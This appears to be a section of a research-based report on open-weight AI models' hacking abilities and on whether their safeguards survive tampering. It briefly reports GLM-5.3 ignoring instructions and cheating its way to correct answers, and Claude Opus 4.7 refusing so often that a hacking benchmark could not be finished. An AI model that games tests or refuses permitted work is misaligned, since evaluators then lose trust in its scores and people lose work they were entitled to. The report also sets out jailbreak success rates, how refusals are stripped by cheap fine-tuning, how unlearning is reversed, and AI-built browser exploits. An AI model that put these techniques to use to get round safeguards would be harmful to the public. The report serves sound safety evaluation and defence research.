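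Later estimates did not show the gap shrinking further. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 first among open models and put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The ranking used an index that the research group Epoch AI first built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research instead measured how long a human would need for the hardest jobs a model can do, and estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. For AI capabilities in general, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate.

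GLM-5.3 may not have kept its lead for long. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early benchmark results suggested it might be better at hacking. In Lambert (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, the hosts asked why a model with "such incredible benchmarks" had met a mixed reaction.

### Which requests does GLM-5.2 refuse?

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve both good and bad ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

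CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests. It usually resisted even public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's refusals. But on ten ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 messages, it never refused.

The results probably differ because the tests asked for different things. CAISI wrote each of its 30 requests to state a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Building an exploit, however, is ordinary work for a professional security tester, and a request to build one need not mention a crime. Z.ai seems to have trained the model to recognise stated bad intentions, which guards against criminals careless enough to reveal theirs. Any stricter rule would also block some defenders, as happened to Hugging Face when closed models refused to read its attack logs.

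GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count against the model's safeguards even though it wouldn't help a terrorist.

All these figures describe the model as Z.ai trained it. CAISI calls them a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because someone who runs the model privately can remove its refusals. People can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

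### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and released the weights after a two-week delay, which gave security partners time to examine the model. The company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. In the company's own results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench.

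Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and given only to selected defenders because the model could build complete attacks by itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3 had a similarly strong ability to do this. The blogger Vonk (2026) gives the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 further tasks that required taking full control of an open-source program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

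The differences between 50 and 56 successes and between 4% and 6% are small enough that chance alone would often produce them in samples of this size. Z.ai's new model could therefore be as good as Mythos Preview at this work, or somewhat worse. Both models failed at V8 in more than six out of seven attempts, but failure matters little to an attacker who can cheaply try again. The improvement over GLM-5.2 is more striking. Two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had a model that sometimes completed tasks GLM-5.2 never did.

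Anthropic also tested the safeguards in simulated attacks. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The comparison is most useful for choosing between hosted services, since people who download GLM-5.3's weights can remove its refusals.

Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and because it had justified restricting Mythos Preview partly by predicting that other developers would soon match that model. Z.ai also benefits if GLM-5.3 looks strong, so the two companies' agreement about its hacking skill is weak evidence of that skill.

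Government testers provide more useful evidence. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues note, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This supports Anthropic on the model's rank among open models but does not show how close it comes to Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

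GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model also got correct answers by cheating, which is a reason to be careful with any score where nobody checked how the model got its answers.

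Barry's index may put GLM-5.3 somewhat further back than Anthropic does. Six or seven months before the model's August launch is early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the same lag counted from October, when the estimate appeared, points to roughly the time of that announcement. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for this kind of work, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. It may well be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and further behind at much else.

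### Who gains more in software?

Security teams and criminals look for the same software flaws, so a better tool for finding them helps both. A criminal can use a flaw as soon as a working exploit exists, but defenders have to fix the program and then update every machine that runs it.

Mozilla publishes the corrected code for a Firefox flaw some time before the update reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, anyone who studies the correction can work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it, and it did this for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the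 fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened, including those of Z.ai, the model's developer.

Those thousand-dollar attacks came after more than $100,000 of research spending, which included building a realistic environment. A similar additional amount spent on Chrome produced no working attack, though Ament and colleagues do not take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They also make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall. Lambert (2026) adds in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an exploit is one of several steps, since a criminal still has to set up the web page and get people to visit it.

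The experiment complicates a popular argument for giving defenders better tools. Repairing a flaw makes users safer once they install the update, but until then attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. A browser that updates itself every week closes this gap quickly, while a hospital running old equipment may take months or never update.

Defenders have nevertheless found many flaws with both closed and open models. The largest count comes from Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic gave to roughly 200 vetted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. According to SC Media, Z.ai reported that the open model GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, some dating back about 40 years.

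Both totals count discovered flaws, which remain dangerous until someone repairs them, and volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source code in their spare time. The Firefox work includes one case that led to a repair. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on an undisclosed flaw as well as the published fixes. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the 27 October release. This should make later attacks of this kind harder.

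Open models also help defenders after an attack has begun. The clearest example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. The Next Web quotes him as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own machines, and few hospitals have both.

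Gated access to the most capable closed models has a related weakness, which is that most defenders don't have it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for the defenders who do. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the industry withheld Mythos from defenders just as attackers gained a near-frontier model they could run in secret. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai was advertising a product, but the complaint has substance, because the two hundred organisations with gated access are a tiny share of those that criminals attack.

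However, those organisations include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and fixes to their software also protect users outside Project Glasswing. Gating serves small defenders badly when the flaw is in software they wrote themselves, or when they need to investigate a break-in immediately.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that the question of gating no longer matters. He reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can keep these capabilities away from malicious actors any longer. That goes a little too far. If restricting Mythos Preview delayed attackers by even four or five months, Mozilla and others used that time to repair flaws that a criminal with GLM-5.3 could otherwise have found in September.

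On present evidence, open models probably help well-staffed organisations that update quickly at least as much as they help the people attacking them, but probably leave slow, poorly staffed ones worse off. No one has measured the net effect.

### Why biology may be different

AISI warns against using hacking tests to draw conclusions about other dangers. The case for caution with open models is often strongest in biology, where the comparison between attack and defence differs in several ways.

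Amodei uses the Covid-19 vaccines to argue that a biological defence takes far longer to deliver than a software patch. A model that helped someone make a virus more dangerous might also help a laboratory design a vaccine, but clinical trials would still take time. A lag of several months that is very useful to a browser maker may therefore do little for public health.

Biological attacks also require more physical work than hacking does. A hacker can run exploit code and see within seconds whether it works. A biological design does nothing until someone with equipment, materials and practical skill has made it, and each mistake can delay the work by weeks. A model equally good at both subjects would therefore probably give a hacker more immediate help than it gives a would-be bioterrorist. How much protection this provides depends on how much of the laboratory skill a model can teach, which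 written questions like CAISI's cannot measure.

Society can also learn from small failures in software. When criminals exploit a flaw and companies lose money, engineers fix it and change how they work. With a virus that spreads between people, the first successful attack could be a catastrophe. So even someone comfortable with open hacking tools could reasonably want much stronger evidence before the release of a model that is good at biology. That evidence is thin so far. SaferAI places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind closed models on biology tasks, but this is weak evidence of whether an amateur could use its answers.

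### What harm has anyone recorded?

In hacking, what models can do in tests is far from what people have done with them. A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He said GLM-5.3 had reached that level of capability. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He treated the alarm about open models as a prediction that events could prove wrong.

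Later events were harder to interpret. In late October, software companies disclosed an unusual number of critical vulnerabilities, including some in GitLab, where programmers store and manage code. People began calling the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert mostly stands by his earlier view but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" understates the expensive work ahead for anyone who had not expected turbulence. He still thinks open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders.

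None of this is recorded harm from open models. Disclosing a vulnerability is often the first step towards fixing it, and thieves stole from cryptocurrency exchanges long before AI could help them. OpenAI's closed models carried out the most thoroughly investigated break-in by AI agents, the one at Hugging Face.

The lack of evidence Lambert points to is weak reassurance, though, because Z.ai cannot monitor private copies of GLM-5.3, and victims of an attack will rarely learn which model, if any, wrote the code used against them. Saxe expects criminals to sell access to powerful open models on a black market, as they already do with stolen passwords. If he is right, investigators may find the market before they can trace particular attacks to it.

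The best-documented harm is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that people most often make it with modified open-weight image models. Making such an image is already a misuse of the model, and police and child-protection groups can examine the result, so the danger doesn't have to be inferred from a benchmark.

Generating child abuse images does not help protect children, whereas a tool that breaks into a browser can also be used to defend it. The images can depict real children, and realistic ones make it harder for investigators to tell whether the child in a picture exists and needs help. Open models' lag behind the frontier does not prevent this harm, because an image model only has to be good enough to produce a convincing picture.

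## Do safeguards added after training survive once anyone can modify the model?

GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests that US government testers gave it, but anyone who downloads its weights can train it to stop refusing. Researchers have spent several years trying to build safeguards that survive such retraining. In outside tests, the best of these last for several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. An attacker can run that many steps on a small model in minutes.

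### Why refusals are easy to remove

Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training. Refusal training comes later and only has to make refusal the most likely reply to a harmful request, which it can do without removing any of the knowledge needed to answer. It therefore changes a model's replies much more than its knowledge, and a little further training can change those replies again.

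In a May 2026 test, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware, according to the report carried in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). In tests with the safety group Alice, modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded room and wrote code to steal credit card details. These results show that the models no longer refused such requests, but they do not show how much practical help the models gave.

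The law firm Akerman reports that Google described the problem as a familiar one that affects every open model. Meta would not comment directly, but cited its policy against releasing a model that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless the company has first mitigated that risk. That policy depends on the mitigations working, and training a model to refuse requests is a poor mitigation once the weights are public.

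Refusals can also weaken by accident, as Tse and colleagues warn. Xiangyu Qi and co-authors found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues saw the same effect in newer models in *TamperBench* (2026). They graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after attacks meant to remove its safeguards.

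Their comparison tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 attempts at different settings for each pairing. They counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth, because an incoherent model is of little use to an attacker. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. Most were small, but larger size gave no protection in a preliminary test of one attack, where the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version 0.83.

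### Unlearning

If refusals fail because the knowledge is still in the weights, developers can try to remove it through unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the idea to privacy concerns such as the "right to be forgotten". For dangerous knowledge, a developer collects a forget set of text on the hazardous subject and a retain set of material the model should still handle well. A common method called RMU trains the model until its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) resemble random noise on the forget set, while trying to leave everything else unchanged.

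Researchers usually check the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions test expert knowledge close to weapons work, but not weapons work itself. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The model's score on the biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, it averaged 64.9%.

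An attacker may not have to reteach a model the biology that unlearning was meant to remove. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach. The researchers who ran the experiment concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training.

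The survey also explains why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Training searches for weights that give a low loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing at its task. One standard unlearning method ends at a point where the loss is low but rises steeply all around, so a small change to the weights is enough to undo the work. Some newer methods look for a point where the loss stays low across a wide range of nearby weights. They train the model so that the unlearned knowledge does not return even under the most damaging small change to its weights that the training program can find.

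Users can undo unlearning without meaning to. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* notes that quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to fit a model on a smaller machine, can restore the removed knowledge. It also cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what several methods had supposedly removed.

Some researchers would rather teach the model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals receives incorrect instructions. Casper and colleagues report that this approach does not yet generalise reliably and can disrupt other things the model has learned.

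### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make safeguards last by putting an attacker inside the training process. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), searches for starting weights from which an attacker's fine-tuning fails. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard to the model. For hazardous knowledge, this is a form of unlearning similar to RMU.
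2. The training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. It tests the attacked copy on hazardous text and calculates which changes to the copy's weights would make the attack less successful.
4. It applies those changes to the original weights, together with a correction that preserves the model's performance on ordinary text.
5. It discards the copy and repeats the process 750 times, with a varying mix of attacks.

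The fourth step is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the starting weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible for a large model. Tamirisa and colleagues instead assume that a change to the weights that would help at the end of the attack also helps at the start.

In mathematical terms, the defender solves this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim A_{\mathrm{train}}}\left[ L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\mathrm{TR}}) \right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

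- $\theta$ is the set of weights the defender will release, and $\min_{\theta}$ means choosing the weights that make the whole expression as small as possible.
- $A_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the collection of simulated attacks, $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ is the set of weights after one of them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from the collection.
- $D_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is text on the hazardous subject. $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still does badly on that text.
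- $D_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is ordinary text, and $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is low when the model the defender releases still handles it well.
- $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}$ are numbers that set how much each goal counts. For biology and hacking they were 4 and 1.

The retain loss has two parts of its own:

$$L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\mathrm{retain}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{retain}}}\left[ L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x) \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

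Here $x$ is a passage of ordinary text, and $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the model's error in predicting the next fragment of it. $h_{\theta}(x)$ are the model's activations for the passage, and $h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)$ are its activations before tamper-resistance training, when it had only its initial safeguard. The last term is the squared distance between the two, so it penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently from before.

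The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Earlier work had reversed the attacker's goal by making the model's predictions on hazardous text as wrong as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible, with its probability spread evenly over the possible next words, worked better. By the end of training, this held back the simulated attacker at every step.

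They then ran up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on the finished models. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly. The results after attack are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
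| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

By these figures, TAR was a large advance, although it lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After attack, 64% of attempts to get harmful answers still succeeded against a version of TAR designed to protect refusals, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

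### Why the reported durability was misleading

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version claims hundreds. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined the early claim and RepNoise, another defence, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards noise. They used the models the inventors had released and only the kinds of attack the inventors said their defences could resist.

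Repeating the tests changed the result. The RepNoise team's code had always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the training speeds, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. They also repeated three of the TAR team's attacks, and in each case the best of five runs raised the biology score above 60%. The original numbers were within the range of these results, so the inventors had not misreported anything. But an attacker can try five times and keep the best model, so the average run is a poor measure of the protection.

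Attacks also succeeded more reliably when Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training software with a widely used standard version. Slightly different training settings defeated TAR too, whose resistance seems to have come largely from making the attacker's first few training steps unstable. In one case, fine-tuning the TAR model only on text from the retain set restored most of the hazardous knowledge.

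The way a model was tested could make a safeguard look stronger than it was. The first TAR model for biology scored about 25% on WMDP, about what guessing would produce. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format the model normally receives, and read its full answers, it scored over 45%. TAR's inventors had meanwhile found unwanted biology text in their retain set and released a corrected model, which no longer had this weakness. But the new model often produced nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% without the defence. It also complied with more harmful requests unrelated to biology than the original model did.

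Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model should likewise specify the modifications it covers. Testers should search thoroughly within those limits, repeat each attack, and report the worst result along with the average. They also need to test the model's ordinary abilities broadly, because a defence that ruins the model also makes it less dangerous. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which shows when a defence starts to fail.

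### How long the newest defences last

Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests. The defences' inventors often report thousands of steps or more. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences, attacked them at full strength, and found none that held while preserving the model's abilities. One defence, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and made no difference to two other models.

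Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when an attacker keeps training the model for longer. They applied six defences, not including TAR, to four models and attacked each combination at three training speeds for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmfulness, while the unprotected model reached 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first third of the attack.

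One defence, VAA, did withstand the attack on one model, Zephyr, keeping it below 0.07 throughout. But VAA had lowered Zephyr's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and do not know whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

They argue that these failures have a common cause. All fifteen defences they surveyed prepare the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains for a short time. TAR, for example, trains the model against simulated attacks of 64 steps. The defender has to choose that limit before release, and the attacker can then examine the model and train past it.

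Some of the fifteen defences train the model so that learning to give harmful answers damages its general abilities. An attacker may still make the model harmful, but the damage is meant to leave it useless. In tests by Zloczower and colleagues, one of these defences, CTRAP, did not do enough damage. On Zephyr at the highest training speed, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while the score for general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

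Simulating longer attacks during training helps somewhat. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates attacks of 300 steps and saves computing time by reusing each one for many defensive updates. The paper tests it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 2,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. On one benchmark, 18% of the model's answers were harmful after the attack, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. But the attack used data from the same collection as the simulated attacks. When the attack used data from another collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. A real attacker can choose data the defender has never seen, so several hundred steps is still the figure to rely on.

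Even a defence that lasted ten times as long might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they are unsure whether finding suitable training data would be an obstacle. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on a small model cost about $200. Each step costs more on a larger model, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether larger models also need more steps. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the hardware may be a bigger barrier than the safeguard. But only one person has to remove the safeguard, because they can then publish the altered weights for everyone else.

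These results are a large part of the case for leaving dangerous text out of pre-training, so that the model has less hazardous knowledge for an attacker to recover.

### What a removable safeguard still does

Most people who download a model are not trying to make it dangerous. A company that puts an open-weight model in a homework app benefits from refusals that work when it installs the model, and its users usually can't alter the weights. The main threat to those refusals is the company's own fine-tuning, which is much easier to defend against than a determined attacker. CRL, one of the defences Hossain and colleagues tested, did nothing useful against hostile attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but reduced the model's average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

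Defences also do better when only a little harmful material gets into the training data. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack of at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful examples, roughly what might happen if a business failed to clean its customer records. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength attack. Qi and colleagues consider such limited protection real progress, provided developers are clear about which threat it addresses.

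Refusals also make it slightly harder for a malicious user to get a harmful answer. The Financial Times needed less than ten minutes to remove them, and someone without the skill can look for a version that another person has already altered. Refusals will still put off people who ask on impulse or don't know that such versions exist. A developer deciding whether to publish weights can reasonably count on refusals to prevent accidents and some casual misuse, but should assume that anyone determined to misuse the model will have a copy without them.

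## Can dangerous knowledge be left out during training?

Refusal training and unlearning leave hazardous knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can recover it. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it, usually by removing hazardous documents before training, a method called pretraining data filtering. In biology, filtered models have withstood far larger amounts of hostile fine-tuning than models with safeguards added later. But anyone with the weights and the removed documents can still teach the model what it missed, and in published experiments the computing for this cost less than $100.

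### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Training a model on a handful of unrelated examples can undo unlearning, but it can't restore knowledge of a subject if the original training data left out the relevant documents. The attacker has to find text on the subject and train the model on enough of it for the model to learn it.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out during training suits open release because people who download the model have no filter or refusal to switch off. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about a study of the same name, the non-profit EleutherAI argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use a model through services its developer monitors.

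The drawback is that the developer has to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

### The "Deep Ignorance" study

The most thorough public test comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. Working mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, they trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and filtered the training text in two stages:

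1. Meta's Llama 3.3 listed key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple program then searched the training text and flagged any document that contained two or more of these terms. About 92% of the documents passed and needed no further check.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and removed those it scored as hazardous.

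Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which made up 8.4% of the pre-training data. A weaker version used the classifier only in the last phase of training.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model of the same design on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. They also gave it a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text.

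The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the multiple-choice biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, well above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. In a second test, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder test. On ordinary multiple choice, filtering lowered the score, but circuit breaking lowered it slightly more.

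The difference between the two defences appeared when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on the 24,453 hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added later. The table summarises the results for both defences.

| Challenge | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
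|---|---|---|
| Hostile fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Hazardous knowledge did not return | Protection soon disappeared |
| A passage containing the answer, placed in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Hostile fine-tuning and such a passage together | Failed | Failed |

The result for harmless fine-tuning may matter most to ordinary users who adapt a model to their own documents.

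O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. All their models were weak for their size, and none had the usual training to follow instructions. The study is good evidence that filtering can remove specialised knowledge without much loss of other abilities, but it provides little evidence about how a frontier model would behave.

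### Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities.

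Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25% and the filter removed a third of the margin above that. But the score fell by less than three percentage points, and the unfiltered model's score was not far above guessing. The experiment supports the claim that filtering can be selective, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. Only O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering resists tampering.

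Anthropic tested several classifiers for filtering training data, and the most accurate on artificial test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content. Running it on everything would have taken too much computation, so the team used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained without any filter, probably because the artificial documents were a poor guide to real ones.

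Large companies reveal little about what they remove from training data. Fortune (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, as calling them "incredibly secretive". OpenAI disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite later work that found this filtering ineffective. Since developers often don't publish how much they removed, outsiders can't tell whether a failure comes from the method or from the particular filter.

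### How much does it cost to put the knowledge back?

Ten thousand steps is far more than other safeguards withstand, but it is well within an attacker's budget. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack costs about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already has suitable text.

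O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text may be the main obstacle for an attacker. They note that WMDP, which includes the documents they used in their attack, cost more than $200,000 to make. That overstates what an attacker would spend, because it includes writing thousands of exam questions that an attacker doesn't need. Still, collecting good material on weapons is harder than renting a chip for a day, and someone without expertise may not recognise which material is good. As with removing refusals, however, only one person has to do the work and publish the result.

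Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of two such models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, had already left many viral sequences out of their training data in case someone used the models to design dangerous viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

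Filtering worked selectively, and it had more effect on larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Public databases hold most of the relevant sequences, so obtaining the data would not have slowed an attacker down.

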